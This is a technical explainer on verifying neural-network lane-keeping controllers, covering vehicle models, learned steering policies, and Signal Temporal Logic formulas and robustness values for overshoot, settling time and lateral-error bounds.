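# Formal verification of learned lane-keeping controllers against control-theoretic requirements

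## The steering loop, the learned controller and what it means to verify them

A lane-keeping system steers a car so that it stays near the middle of its lane. Many times a second, it estimates where the car is, computes a steering angle and sends it to the front wheels. Engineers traditionally wrote the rule for the angle by hand and used control theory to predict how the car would respond. In a learned lane keeper, a neural network replaces that rule. Formal verification tries to establish, by proof or by evidence of stated reliability, that the car still meets the requirements engineers set for the older controllers. The car should not swing far past the lane centre, it should settle quickly, and its sideways error should stay within a bound.

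### Two errors and a bicycle

In a straight lane, the lateral deviation, e1, is the sideways distance between the car and the lane's center line. The yaw error, e2, is the angle between the car's heading and the direction of the lane. Both are positive to the left, so a car that is left of the line and pointing further left has positive e1 and e2.

Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, consider a lane 3.5 m wide and a car 2 m wide, which leaves 0.75 m on each side when the car is centred. An e1 of 0.4 m uses more than half of that margin. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), a yaw error e2 of 0.1 radian, just under 6°, moves the car sideways at 1.5 m/s. This motion takes the car away from the line if e1 and e2 have the same sign, and back towards it if their signs differ.

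Papers measure from different points on the car. *NeuroDOB* (2025), which describes a steering controller with a neural component, takes e1 at the centre of gravity, while *Safety-Aware Bayesian Inference of Personalized Lane Keeping Controllers with Hardware-in-the-Loop Validation* (2026) uses the middle of the rear axle. With 1.6 m between those points, a yaw error of 0.1 radian makes their lateral positions differ by 16 cm, which matters when a requirement is specified in centimetres.

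The simplest useful description of the car's motion is the kinematic bicycle model. It merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, and it assumes that each wheel rolls exactly where it points. Astrom and Murray (2019), in *Vehicle steering*, use a model of this kind for the running example of their control textbook. In terms of the two errors it becomes

$$\dot e_1 = v\,\sin e_2, \qquad \dot e_2 = \frac{v}{L}\tan\delta - v\kappa$$

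where a dot means rate of change, v is the speed, L the wheelbase (the distance between the axles), δ the front steering angle and κ the curvature of the road, one divided by the radius of the bend. The term vκ is the rate at which the lane itself turns, accurate when the errors are small. Steering changes the heading, and only the heading changes the position. That is where overshoot comes from: unless the controller straightens up early, the car reaches the line with its nose still pointing across it.

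For small angles the sine and tangent nearly equal the angles themselves, which gives the linear form

$$\dot e_1 = v\,e_2, \qquad \dot e_2 = \frac{v}{L}\,\delta - v\kappa .$$

The approximation introduces little error: the sine is off by less than 1% at a yaw error of 0.2 radian, and the tangent by a little over 2% at a steering angle of 15°. So in gentle lane keeping, most of the nonlinearity that makes verification hard comes from the network, and very little from the car's geometry. The dynamic bicycle model, which most of the controllers below use, drops the assumption that wheels roll in the direction they point. It adds tyre forces, and with them two more state variables, the car's lateral velocity and its yaw rate (how fast it is turning).

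### Where the steering network comes from

One way to obtain a steering network is to train it to copy a controller that already works. The controller copied is usually model predictive control (MPC), which at each step uses a model of the car to plan the steering a short time ahead, applies the first move of the plan and plans again. MathWorks' *Imitate MPC Controller for Lane Keeping Assist*, a worked example from the company behind MATLAB, trains a network with three hidden layers of 45 neurons on randomly generated driving states, each paired with the MPC's steering angle. The network has six inputs: e1, e2, lateral velocity, yaw rate, the previous steering angle and the rate at which the road turns. Engineers usually copy a controller this way to compute the steering faster, although MathWorks concedes that the network is not faster than the MPC in this small example.

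A known weakness of copying is that records of an expert's driving cover only the states the expert gets into. A network that steers slightly worse drifts into states for which it has no examples, and its errors compound. In *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) address this by letting the network drive, computing the MPC's output for the states it reached and retraining on the enlarged set. Their network has eight inputs (e1, e2, four samples of road curvature, speed and the previous steering angle) and steers a small model car at 0.15 m/s. For the plain imitator, retraining cut the root-mean-square lateral error from 5.7 to 4.7 cm.

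Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The network tries out steering commands, usually in simulation, a reward formula scores the result, and training shifts the network towards commands that earn more over time. The simplest variant, the deep Q-network (DQN), picks from a fixed list of actions: the network predicts the long-run reward of each one, and the controller takes the highest. In MathWorks' *Train DQN Agent for Lane Keeping Assist* the list holds 31 steering angles, one per whole degree from −15° to 15°. The six inputs are e1, e2, their rates of change and their integrals over time. The car drives at 15 m/s, each training run starts from a random e1 within ±0.5 m and a random e2 within ±0.1 radian, and the reward at each step is

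$$r = -(10e_1^2 + 5e_2^2 + 2u^2 + 5\dot e_1^2 + 5\dot e_2^2)$$

with u the previous steering command.

Under the kinematic model, a vehicle with a 2.8 m wheelbase needs a constant steering angle of about 0.16° to follow the example's road, which has a radius of 1,000 m. The DQN's list contains only whole degrees, and none is close enough, so the DQN can stay on the line only by switching between angles.

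Other algorithms can output any steering angle within a range. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) trains one network to output the angle and a second to estimate future reward. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC) both train a probability distribution over angles. PPO limits how much each update can change the distribution, and SAC adds a bonus for keeping it spread out during training. Gao, Singh and colleagues (2025) built a discrete and a continuous version of the same PPO-based lane keeper for small robot cars in *CRLLK*. On a simulated loop, the continuous version strayed about 3 cm from the lane centre on average and the discrete version about 7 cm, but the distance covered varied far more with the continuous version.

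The inputs to these controllers vary widely. The SAC lane keeper of Tatari (2026), in *A Hybrid End-to-End and Modular Control Architecture Toward Safe Vehicle Lateral Control*, has four: e1, e2, lateral velocity and yaw rate. The PPO steering network in *Multi-Agent Orchestration with the Common-Sense Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) takes the offset from the lane centre, the road's curvature, the speed and the distance to whatever is in front. Hosseini Miangoleh, Jalal Aghdasian and Abdollahi (2025), in *BLIP-FusePPO*, give a PPO network a camera image, laser range readings, the output of a classical controller and an encoded caption of the scene. Verification is much easier with the short lists, because a model of the car can supply every input. With an image, verification would also require a model of the camera and the road, unless a separate network first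 turns the image into an offset and a heading, as in *Robust Offset-Free Lane-Keeping Control Framework for Vision-Only Automated Vehicles* (2026).

None of these training methods directly optimizes overshoot or settling time. The DQN's reward adds up squared errors, and a controller can score well on such a sum while failing a requirement from some starting states. In Tatari's results, from a start of e1 = 0.2 m and e2 = 0.05 radian, the SAC network had a root-mean-square lateral error of 1.7 cm, against 2.8 cm for a tuned MPC. But the MPC brought the error to zero, while the SAC network left an error of about 4 mm. That is acceptable if the requirement is to settle within 1 cm, but the network would fail a 1 mm requirement however long it ran.

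Tatari then ran five SAC networks, which differed only in their random training seed, from a grid of 25 starts with e1 up to ±0.4 m and e2 up to ±0.1 radian. The car ended up more than a metre off the line in 3 of the 125 runs, whereas the MPC never failed. Tatari attributes the failures to the rarity of corner starts in training. In all three failed runs, e1 and e2 started at their extremes with the same sign, so the car began far to one side and heading further out.

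### Overshoot belongs to the loop

Overshoot (how far e1 or e2 passes its target before turning back) and settling time (how long until it stays within a stated band around the target) are properties of the closed loop, in which the network steers the car model and the car's new state determines the next steering angle. The network alone has neither property because it is only a function from a few numbers to a steering angle.

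The classical case shows what engineers lose when a network takes over. On a straight road, let the steering be proportional to both errors, δ = −k₁e₁ − k₂e₂. Substituting this into the linear model gives

$$\ddot e_1 + \frac{v k_2}{L}\,\dot e_1 + \frac{v^2 k_1}{L}\,e_1 = 0,$$

the equation of a damped spring, with natural frequency $\omega = v\sqrt{k_1/L}$ and damping ratio $\zeta = k_2/(2\sqrt{k_1 L})$. The roots of $s^2 + 2\zeta\omega s + \omega^2 = 0$ are the poles of the closed loop, and they fix how fast the error dies away and how much it oscillates. Friedland, in *Control System Design*, treats the general version, in which the designer chooses the gains (here k₁ and k₂) so as to put the poles where they should be.

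The requirements on overshoot and settling time can be checked with formulas based on the poles. A car that starts off-centre but parallel to the lane overshoots by a fraction $e^{-\pi\zeta/\sqrt{1-\zeta^2}}$ of its starting offset and settles to within 2% of that offset after roughly 4/(ζω) seconds. For v = 15 m/s, L = 2.8 m, k₁ = 0.05 radian per metre and k₂ = 0.52, ω is about 2 per second and ζ is about 0.7. This gives an overshoot of about 5% and a settling time of about 2.9 seconds, so a car that starts 0.4 m from the centreline overshoots it by about 2 cm.

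These figures hold for offsets of any size, because doubling the starting error in a linear loop exactly doubles the response. Responses also add, so two simulations, one from a pure e1 error and one from a pure e2 error, determine the response from every combination of the two, as long as the steering stays within its limits. A network's responses need not scale or add in this way. Its response from 0.4 m need not be twice its response from 0.2 m, so a good run from one start does not guarantee a good run from a nearby start.

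For the same reason, accuracy at imitation is a poor measure of driving performance. On test data, the MathWorks imitator had a root-mean-square error of 0.025 radian (1.4°) relative to the MPC's steering angle. A constant error of that size, added to the linear controller above, would make the car settle half a metre from the lane centre. The actual network may well be more accurate near the centre, since the test data include very large steering angles, but this can't be determined from the test error alone. MathWorks rightly also does a closed-loop run, from one random start, in which the network and the MPC behave much alike. Vu and colleagues found a mismatch between imitation accuracy and performance on a physical car. The network that stayed closest to the MPC's steering, with a mean error of 1.8°, had a lateral error of 4.7 cm, while another with a mean steering error of 2.3° had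 a lateral error of 3.9 cm.

Overshoot depends on the car as much as on the network. The cars in Tatari's study and in MathWorks' DQN example have nearly the same mass, axle positions and speed, but the front tyres in Tatari's study are about four times as stiff. An overshoot figure therefore applies only to the network, car model and speed used to obtain it.

### Four possible verdicts

To verify a lane keeper, an engineer fixes a closed-loop model, an initial region (a set of starting values of e1 and e2) and a requirement with its time limits. The requirement is usually a formula in Signal Temporal Logic, a formal language for conditions on signals over time. The engineer then has to determine whether every run that starts in the region satisfies the requirement. Simulation can try only some of the region's infinitely many starting points. *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems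 using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (Fan, Qin and colleagues, 2020), which uses MathWorks' DQN lane keeper as a test case, notes that the problem is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly for every system.

Narrower versions are decidable in principle. The question splits into a finite number of linear cases if the car model is linear, time advances in steps up to a fixed end, and the network consists of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero otherwise. But the DQN above has 48 such units, so there are up to 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion, on-off patterns at each of the 150 steps of a 15-second run. Most of these patterns never occur, but the difficulty is ruling them out without checking each one.

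The best outcome is a proof that every starting state in the region meets the requirement. Reachable sets can provide one. A program computes a set that is certain to contain every state the closed loop can be in at each moment, then checks the whole set against the requirement. Stability certificates usually prove instead that the car converges to the lane centre, and they bound how far it swings on the way loosely or not at all. All six of Vu and colleagues' networks passed the same stability test, but their lateral errors ranged from 3.9 to 5.7 cm.

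A weaker verdict is that the requirement holds with a stated probability for a start drawn at random from a stated distribution. Statistical model checking obtains this from a large enough number of simulations. Fan and colleagues fit a surrogate model that takes little compute and predicts how well a run will do from its starting point. They then use conformal inference, a method based on held-out samples, to put an error margin around the prediction at the 95% level. The remaining 5% need not be spread evenly. One of Tatari's networks failed at two opposite corners of the grid, and if the failures are confined to small patches around those corners, a 95% statement about the whole region could be true of a controller that leaves the lane every time it starts there. Risk estimation addresses part of this problem by estimating how bad the worst few per cent of runs are.

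The third verdict is a counterexample, a specific starting state from which the closed loop violates the requirement. Falsification is the search for counterexamples, and Tatari's three runs show that even searching a coarse grid can find them. A single counterexample refutes the claim that the requirement holds throughout the region, and anyone with the model can rerun it. An unsuccessful search doesn't prove that the requirement holds, however long it ran.

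Every method leaves some cases undecided. A computed reachable set is usually larger than the true one, so when it touches the forbidden zone, the violation may be real or may come from the overestimate. In Fan and colleagues' method, a region stays unknown when the error margin includes both success and failure. The usual remedy is to cut the region into smaller pieces and try again. Ye and colleagues do this for a related question, whether any steering could keep the car within its margins, and the undetermined part shrinks as the pieces get smaller. The network in their example models the car, not the controller.

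## Writing overshoot, settling time and lateral error bounds as temporal formulas

A program cannot check whether a car "settles quickly" until someone chooses a tolerance and a deadline. *Mining Requirements From Closed-Loop Control Models* (Jin, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) lists requirements encountered in the car industry, including "signal should eventually settle". Two engineers could disagree about whether the same simulation meets this requirement. Signal Temporal Logic (STL) removes the disagreement because the engineer has to specify both the tolerance and the deadline.

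Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced signal temporal logic (STL) in 2004. *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2018) describes it as an extension of linear temporal logic, which software engineers use for sequences of true-or-false states. STL adds continuous time and comparisons between a measured quantity and a number. A lane keeper needs both because its errors are real numbers that change continuously.

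### Predicates, "always" and "eventually"

The smallest formulas are predicates, comparisons such as |e1| < 0.025 that are true or false at each moment of a run. In the grammar that Fan and colleagues use, a predicate compares f(x) with a constant c, where x stands for all the signals of the run (e1, e2 and whatever else the simulator records) and f is any function that turns their current values into one number. The symbols ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and") and ∨ ("or") build new formulas from existing ones, written φ and ψ. An implication φ → ψ abbreviates ¬φ ∨ ψ, so it is true whenever φ is false.

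Three more operators are about time, and each carries an interval [a, b] in seconds:

- G (always): G[a,b] φ is true at time t if φ is true at every moment from t + a to t + b.
- F (eventually): F[a,b] φ is true at time t if φ is true at one or more of those moments.
- U (until): φ U[a,b] ψ is true at time t if ψ becomes true at some moment in that window and φ holds all the way up to it.

A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at time 0. A nested operator's interval is measured from the moment at which the operator is evaluated, not from the start of the run. For example, G[0,15](φ → F[0,1] ψ) requires that, for each time in the first 15 seconds at which φ holds, ψ holds within one second of that time.

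A formula may refer to times after the simulation ends. Bartocci and colleagues evaluate it only over the simulated time, so "always" holds if no violation occurs before the simulation ends, and "eventually" fails if the event has not occurred by then. Jin and colleagues instead assume that every signal keeps its last value forever.

### From true or false to a number

A true-or-false verdict treats a car that misses its tolerance by a millimetre like one that leaves the road. The robustness value ρ replaces the verdict with a margin. It follows the structure of the formula:

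$$
\begin{aligned}
\rho(f(x)\ge c,\;t) &= f(x(t)) - c\\
\rho(\neg\varphi,\;t) &= -\rho(\varphi,t)\\
\rho(\varphi\wedge\psi,\;t) &= \min\big(\rho(\varphi,t),\,\rho(\psi,t)\big)\\
\rho(\varphi\vee\psi,\;t) &= \max\big(\rho(\varphi,t),\,\rho(\psi,t)\big)\\
\rho(\mathbf G_{[a,b]}\varphi,\;t) &= \min_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\rho(\varphi,t')\\
\rho(\mathbf F_{[a,b]}\varphi,\;t) &= \max_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\rho(\varphi,t')
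\end{aligned}
$$

An "and" has only as much margin as its weaker half, which is why it takes the minimum. "Always" is an "and" over every moment in the interval, and "eventually" is an "or". For the formula G[2,15](|e1| < 0.025), the rules reduce to

$$\rho = 0.025 - \max_{2\le t\le 15}|e_1(t)| ,$$

so the single worst moment between 2 and 15 seconds fixes the value.

A positive value means that the run satisfies the formula, and a negative value means that it violates it. A value of exactly zero doesn't settle the question, because a car whose lateral error peaks at 0.025 m violates "less than" but satisfies "at most". The size of the value gives a margin within which the run can change without changing the verdict, a theorem stated in Nenzi's lecture slides *Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024). If a run has a robustness value of 0.01 m for the formula above, any other run whose e1 differs from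 the first run's by less than 0.01 m at every moment gets the same verdict. An engineer who knows that the simulator's e1 is wrong by at most 0.005 m can therefore trust that verdict.

### A worked response

Take a car that starts 0.3 m to the left of the line and returns along

$$e_1(t) = 0.3\,e^{-1.5t}\cos(2t).$$

A linear controller with a damping ratio of 0.6 and a natural frequency of 2.5 per second produces this curve if the car starts turned slightly towards the line, with a yaw error of −0.03 radian at 15 m/s.

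The car crosses the line after 0.79 s and is furthest past it at 1.25 s, when e1 is −0.037 m, an overshoot of 12% of the starting offset. If the car started parallel to the line, the same controller would overshoot by 9.5%. The difference comes from the car's initial sideways speed.

The car first enters the ±0.025 m band at 0.67 s, but it crosses the band and leaves on the far side at 0.97 s. It re-enters at 1.65 s and stays inside, so the settling time is 1.65 s. At 2 s the error is 0.0098 m, and it stays below that value afterwards. The robustness value for G[2,15](|e1| < 0.025) is therefore 0.025 − 0.0098, or about 0.015 m.

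### Classical requirements as formulas

Control engineers define most of these quantities for a step, a sudden change in the controller's target value. *On the Time and Frequency Domain Representations of Signals for CPS Specification* (Mandrioli, Yadav and Bianculli, 2026) defines overshoot and settling time relative to the new target, and rise time as the time the signal takes to go from 10% to 90% of the step. Steady-state error is the difference between the signal and its target once both have stopped changing.

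A lane keeper's target for e1 is always zero, so the starting offset replaces the step, and time 0 replaces the time of the step. With these substitutions, the requirements become short formulas.

| Requirement | Formula | Robustness of the worked response (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Stay within 0.75 m of the line | $\mathbf G_{[0,15]}(\lvert e_1\rvert<0.75)$ | 0.45 |
| Pass the line by less than 5 cm, from a start on the left | $\mathbf G_{[0,15]}(e_1>-0.05)$ | 0.013 |
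| Settle to within 2.5 cm by 2 s | $\mathbf G_{[2,15]}(\lvert e_1\rvert<0.025)$ | 0.015 |
| Get within 3 cm, a tenth of the starting offset, in the first second | $\mathbf F_{[0,1]}(\lvert e_1\rvert<0.03)$ | 0.030 |
| Keep the steady-state error below 5 mm | $\mathbf G_{[10,15]}(\lvert e_1\rvert<0.005)$ | 0.005 |

Overshoot needs the most care. Jin and colleagues limit it with G[t₁,t₂](y − y_ref < c₁), and they limit undershoot, the excursion below the reference, with G[t₁,t₂](y_ref − y < c₂). Here y is e1 and y_ref is zero. A car that starts on the left passes the line towards negative e1, so their undershoot formula limits what a driver would call overshoot. Their overshoot formula then limits how far the car drifts further left before it turns back, which matters if it starts with its nose pointing outwards. For a car that starts on the right, the two formulas swap roles. An initial region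 usually contains both sides, and the requirement has to choose by the sign of e1 at time 0:

$$\big(e_1>0\rightarrow \mathbf G_{[0,15]}(e_1>-0.05)\big)\;\wedge\;\big(e_1<0\rightarrow \mathbf G_{[0,15]}(e_1<0.05)\big)$$

Writing |e1| < 0.05 instead would not work, because any car that starts 5 cm or more from the line would violate the formula before moving.

Textbooks usually state overshoot as a percentage, and this is where STL gets awkward. Boufaied, Jukss and colleagues, in *Signal-Based Properties of Cyber-Physical Systems*, allow the limit to be absolute or relative to the target value. A percentage of a target of zero is useless, so the lane keeper needs a percentage of e1(0). But as Boufaied and colleagues point out, an STL formula cannot refer back to the value a signal had at an earlier instant. They describe an extension, STL*, with an operator that stores such a value. A cheaper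 remedy is to let the simulator output one more signal, a, that holds e1(0) throughout the run. A limit of 10% is then

$$\mathbf G_{[0,15]}\big(a\,e_1\ge -0.1\,a^2\big),$$

which works for starts on either side, although its robustness value comes out in square metres. The worked response violates it, since it overshoots by 12%.

The same restriction affects the requirement for a monotonic rise, in which the vehicle approaches the line without wobbling. Plain STL cannot compare the current value of e1 with an earlier one, but it can state the requirement if the rate of change of e1 is available as a signal. The DQN lane keeper already receives that rate as an input.

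The rise-time row in the table simplifies the textbook definition by counting from time 0. The textbook definition measures the time from 90% down to 10% of the starting offset, which is 0.59 s for the worked response. The row's robustness value of 0.030 is the highest this formula can give. Every run that crosses the line within the first second gets this value, even at a dangerous speed, because "eventually" takes the maximum robustness over that interval.

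Steady-state error has the same form as settling time, with a tighter band and a later start. Tatari's SAC network has a remaining error of about 4 mm, so it would narrowly pass the version in the table.

### Templates that wait for a step

Few control engineers want to write temporal logic by hand. *ST-Lib* (Kapinski, Jin and colleagues, 2016) provides a library of signal templates for automotive control. Each template describes a shape, such as a spike or an overshoot, and has parameters for the engineer to set. Engineers can use the library to sort simulated behaviours by shape and to find the worst parameter values that a given closed-loop model can produce.

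Nenzi's slides give overshoot and settling time in a form that a step in the reference signal r triggers:

$$\mathbf G_{[0,T]}\big(\text{step}(r)\rightarrow \mathbf G_{[0,\tau]}(x-r<c)\big),\qquad \mathbf G_{[0,T]}\big(\text{step}(r)\rightarrow \mathbf G_{[\tau_s,\infty)}(|x-r|<\varepsilon)\big)$$

Here step(r) is true at time t if r rises by more than a set amount within the next δ seconds, where δ is very small. Each step restarts the timing, so one formula can cover a long run with many changes of target.

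Both formulas are useless for a lane keeper if applied unchanged. The reference is always zero, so step(r) is never true, and an implication with a false condition is true. Every run therefore satisfies both formulas, even one in which the car leaves the road. The lane-keeping formulas above avoid this by dropping the step(r) condition.

Another option is to keep a trigger but use a different event. Jin and colleagues write settling time as G[0,T](disturbance → G[η,T](|y − y_ref| < δ)), where "disturbance" is any event the engineer can describe and δ is now the width of the band. For a lane keeper, the start of a bend would be a natural choice. But if that event is defined as a sudden jump in curvature, the formula again depends on a step-like input. A bend that tightens to a radius of 1,000 m over 2 seconds changes the curvature by only 0.00005 per metre in each tenth of a second, so a detector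 set to jumps of 0.0005 per metre misses it. Mandrioli and colleagues met this problem in their own comparison on a drone and an aircraft, where the STL templates worked only on inputs with step-like changes or values held constant between settings, not on ramps. They propose a different logic, based on the frequencies in a signal, that also handles ramps.

### Leaving the threshold open

Engineers often do not know what numbers to put in. Parametric STL lets them leave gaps, as in

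$$\varphi(\tau,c)=\mathbf G_{[\tau,15]}(|e_1|<c),$$

where τ and c are unknown. Jin and colleagues fill the gaps by mining. Their program starts from a few simulated runs and finds values that make the formula true on all of them. A falsifier then tries to produce a run that breaks the result. If it succeeds, the program adds that run to the collection and computes new values. If it gives up, the program returns the current formula.

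The values should be tight, because a loose bound, such as no car in the collection exceeding 500 miles per hour, is true but uninformative. The program therefore searches for values at which a small change, of a size the user sets, would make the formula false. This is easy when the formula is monotonic, meaning that raising a parameter can only make it easier to satisfy (or only harder). The settling formula is monotonic in both parameters, since a later start and a wider band each relax it, so a binary search finds the boundary quickly.

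With two parameters the boundary is a curve, and the user has to choose which parameter to minimize first. For the worked response, fixing the band at 0.025 m gives a settling time of 1.65 s, and fixing the time at 2 s gives a band of 0.0098 m. Jin and colleagues mined the settling band and settling time of the air-fuel ratio in an engine model, using both orders. Minimizing the band first gave a band of 0.005 and a time of 1.41 s, while minimizing the time first gave 0.0075 and 1.24 s.

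A mined formula describes what the controller does, which may not be what it should do, but it can still expose a fault. When Jin and colleagues mined the settling time of the intake pressure in an industrial diesel engine model, the result was close to the end of the simulation, and the error was still above the tolerance. The pressure was oscillating and never settled. They traced the cause to a wrong entry in a lookup table, which the designers fixed.

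The result also depends on how thoroughly the falsifier searches. In a model of an automatic gearbox, Jin and colleagues mined the shortest time the gearbox stays in second gear. With 5 starting points for the search, the result was 1.05 s; with 100 it was 0.14 s, and with 1,000 it was under 0.06 s. A settling time mined for a lane keeper is likewise only the longest the search found, and the true worst case may be longer.

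### The two formulas for the DQN lane keeper

Fan and colleagues check MathWorks' DQN lane keeper from starts with e1 between −0.3 and 0.3 m and e2 between −0.2 and 0.2 radian. They use two formulas:

$$\varphi_{\text{settle}}=\mathbf G_{[2,15]}(|e_1|<0.025),\qquad \varphi_{\text{bounds}}=\mathbf G_{[0,15]}(|e_2|<0.4).$$

The first formula requires the car to settle within 2.5 cm of the line by 2 seconds and stay there until the run ends at 15 seconds. It places no condition on what happens after that. If the controller is slightly unstable and e1 grows from 1 mm by 22% per second, the error is 2 cm at 15 seconds and the run passes, but by 35 seconds the car is more than a metre off the line. A longer simulation would catch this case, but only an argument about all future time, such as a stability certificate, excludes every case of this kind.

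It also places no condition on the first 2 seconds, and the second formula constrains them only weakly. A car at 15 m/s can swing a metre to one side and back within 2 seconds without its yaw error exceeding about 0.1 radian. Such a run could satisfy both formulas even though the car had left its lane. Adding G[0,15](|e1| < 0.75) would exclude it.

Fan and colleagues introduce the pair as examples of overshoot bounds and settling time, but φ_bounds limits the size of the yaw error e2, not its overshoot in the textbook sense. A car whose yaw error starts at 0.2 radian and swings to −0.39 satisfies the formula with an overshoot of 195%. Limiting the size is still defensible, because a car that starts parallel to the line has to build up a yaw error to get back to it, and percentage overshoot is undefined when the starting error is zero. However, the bound of 0.4 radian (23°) is loose, since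 a car at that angle moves sideways at almost 6 m/s.

Settling is sometimes written with "eventually" in front, as in F[0,2] G[0,13](|e1| < 0.025). This is weaker than φ_settle, even though 2 + 13 = 15, because it only requires a moment in the first 2 seconds from which the car stays in the band for 13 seconds. A car that starts in the band and leaves it at 13.5 s satisfies this version but violates φ_settle. The formula guarantees only that the car is in the band from 2 to 13 s. If the inner "always" has no end time, as in F[0,2] G(|e1| < 0.025), the formula is equivalent to φ_settle on a 15-second run.

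### A fixed band makes the start matter

The controller in the worked response is linear, so scaling the starting offset from 0.3 m to A, and the starting yaw error by the same factor, leaves the overshoot at 12%. The settling band, however, stays at 2.5 cm. The error at 2 s is 0.0325·A, so the run satisfies φ_settle only if A is below about 0.77 m.

For this controller, the largest starting offset that passes lies outside the region that Fan and colleagues use. Tightening the deadline slightly, from G[2,15] to G[1.5,15], lowers that limit to 0.24 m, which is inside the region. A car that starts at 0.2 m then meets the requirement and one that starts at 0.3 m fails it, although the controller is linear and treats both the same way. So when Fan and colleagues find that the DQN satisfies φ_settle from some starts and violates it from others, that split alone is not evidence that the network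 behaves oddly.

A band proportional to the starting offset would remove this effect, but it would be too tight for small offsets. The 2.5 cm band is about 8% of a 0.3 m offset, but 8% of a 1 cm offset is only 0.8 mm. No driver would notice an error that small, and a controller limited to whole degrees of steering would struggle to reach that precision. An absolute band is better for safety because the lane has a fixed width, while a relative band is more useful for comparing how two controllers respond.

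### Five patterns for learned controllers

*When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (Song, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) compares learned controllers with classical ones on nine systems, including a lane keeper. It takes the requirements from each model's documentation and sorts them into five patterns, S1 to S5. For the lane keeper, the patterns become the following, where v is the speed:

| Pattern | Formula for lane keeping |
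|---|---|
| S1, hard safety | $\mathbf G_{[0,15]}(\lvert e_1\rvert\le 0.85)$ |
| S2, soft safety | $\mathbf G_{[0,15]}(\lvert e_1\rvert=0\wedge \lvert e_2\rvert=0)$ |
| S3, steady state | $\mathbf F_{[0,15]}\mathbf G_{[0,10]}(\lvert e_1\rvert\le 0.5)$ |
| S4, resilience | $\mathbf G_{[0,15]}\big(\lvert e_1\rvert>0.5\rightarrow \mathbf F_{[0,1]}(\lvert e_1\rvert\le 0.5)\big)$ |
| S5, liveness | $\mathbf F_{[0,15]}(\lvert v\rvert\ge 1)$ |

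S1 is the only formula that a controller must never violate. Whether a lateral error of 0.85 m is safe depends on the lane and the car. With the 0.75 m margin in Ye and colleagues' example, the car would be 10 cm over the lane marking.

S2 requires zero error at all times, which no real run achieves. Song and colleagues use it as a reference for measuring the average and largest error over 100 simulations. S5 is meant to detect controllers that stay safe by doing nothing, but it holds automatically in a model that drives at a constant 15 m/s.

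S3 is weaker than it looks because the 10-second stretch can begin at any time up to 15 s. If the simulation also stops at 15 s, a car could spend 14.9 s outside the half-metre band, enter it just before the end and still pass. This holds for both ways of handling the end of a run. If only the recorded run is checked, there is no violation in the remaining tenth of a second, and if the last value is held constant, the car stays in the band forever. Replacing F[0,15] with F[0,5] would require the full 10 seconds to fall within the run.

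S4 requires that whenever the car is more than 0.5 m from the line, it return to within that distance in one second. How far out it went makes no difference, as an example from Nenzi's slides shows. A signal, sampled every 0.1 s, must exceed 1.5 at least once in every window of 0.2 s. Its samples minus 1.5 are 1, 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, 0.5, 0 and 0.5. The largest value in each successive window is 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, so the formula holds with a robustness value of 0.5. The robustness value would be the same if the −1 were −100. S4 must therefore be used with S1, which limits how far out the car can go.

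S4 also allows the car to leave the band again immediately after it returns. Chen, Paoletti and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems*, separate the two parts of a good recovery. Recoverability is how soon the requirement φ holds again after a violation, and durability is how long it then keeps holding. Their formula is

$$R_{\alpha,\beta}(\varphi)=\neg\varphi\;\mathbf U_{[0,\alpha]}\;\mathbf G_{[0,\beta)}\varphi ,$$

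which means that φ returns within α seconds and then lasts for at least β. In place of one robustness value they report two numbers, the time to spare before α and the time by which φ outlasts β. Lane keeping is one of their test cases, because the two goals conflict there. A controller that steers back hard returns to the lane sooner, but it may overshoot and leave on the other side.

The worked response passes or fails depending on the formula. With the 2.5 cm band as φ, the car recovers after 0.67 s but stays in the band for only 0.3 s before it overshoots and leaves again. For α = 2 and β = 5, it meets the recovery deadline with 1.33 s to spare but falls 4.7 s short of the durability requirement, so it fails. The same run satisfies φ_settle because the car returns to the band for good before the 2-second deadline.

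### Units, duration and the choice of numbers

Joining φ_settle and φ_bounds with "and" gives a single robustness value, the smaller of the two, although φ_settle is measured in metres and φ_bounds in radians. In the worked response, e2 never exceeds 0.032 radian in size, so φ_bounds has a value of 0.37. The value of φ_settle is 0.015, so the joint value is also 0.015 and depends on e1. If the simulator records e1 in centimetres, φ_settle has a value of 1.5, and the joint value becomes 0.37 and depends on e2. The verdict is the same in both cases, but a search for inputs that bring the joint value below zero would start with a different requirement in each. Jin and colleagues use a weighted version of STL, available in the MATLAB toolbox Breach, that gives each predicate a factor to even out such differences. A simple choice is to divide each value by its own threshold, which gives 0.61 for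 settling and 0.92 for heading in any units.

The minimum also does not reflect how long a violation lasts. A car that is 3.5 cm off the line for a tenth of a second and one that stays there for 13 seconds both score −0.01 m on φ_settle. Song and colleagues therefore add finer measures, including the average error and the share of time the car spends in its steady-state band. Jin and colleagues have the simulator compute the root-mean-square error as an additional signal, and an ordinary predicate can then limit its final value. However, this measure depends on the length of the run. For the worked response it is 6.4 cm over the first 5 seconds and 3.7 cm over 15, though almost nothing happens after the fifth second.

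The robustness value also doesn't measure how close a run came to missing its deadline. Chen and colleagues also describe time robustness, which measures how far a run can shift in time before the verdict changes. The response in the worked example could begin 0.35 s late and still settle by 2 s. A steering delay of 0.5 s would exceed that margin, even with 1.5 cm of spare room.

Fan and colleagues give no reason for choosing 0.025 m, 0.4 radian or the 2-second deadline, though these choices can affect whether a controller passes. A common textbook criterion for settling is 2% of the starting offset, which is 6 mm for a 0.3 m start. The worked response takes 2.1 s to settle within 6 mm, so it satisfies φ_settle but would narrowly miss the same deadline under the textbook criterion. The limit on lateral error is the easiest to justify of those discussed here, since it follows from the widths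 of the lane and the car. A few other limits come from road regulations. For settling time and heading, engineers mostly have to decide for themselves what a passenger would tolerate.

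## Searching for starts and roads that break the requirement

The robustness value makes falsification, the search for a counterexample, a minimization problem. A program searches for starting states with lower and lower robustness values until it finds one whose value is negative.

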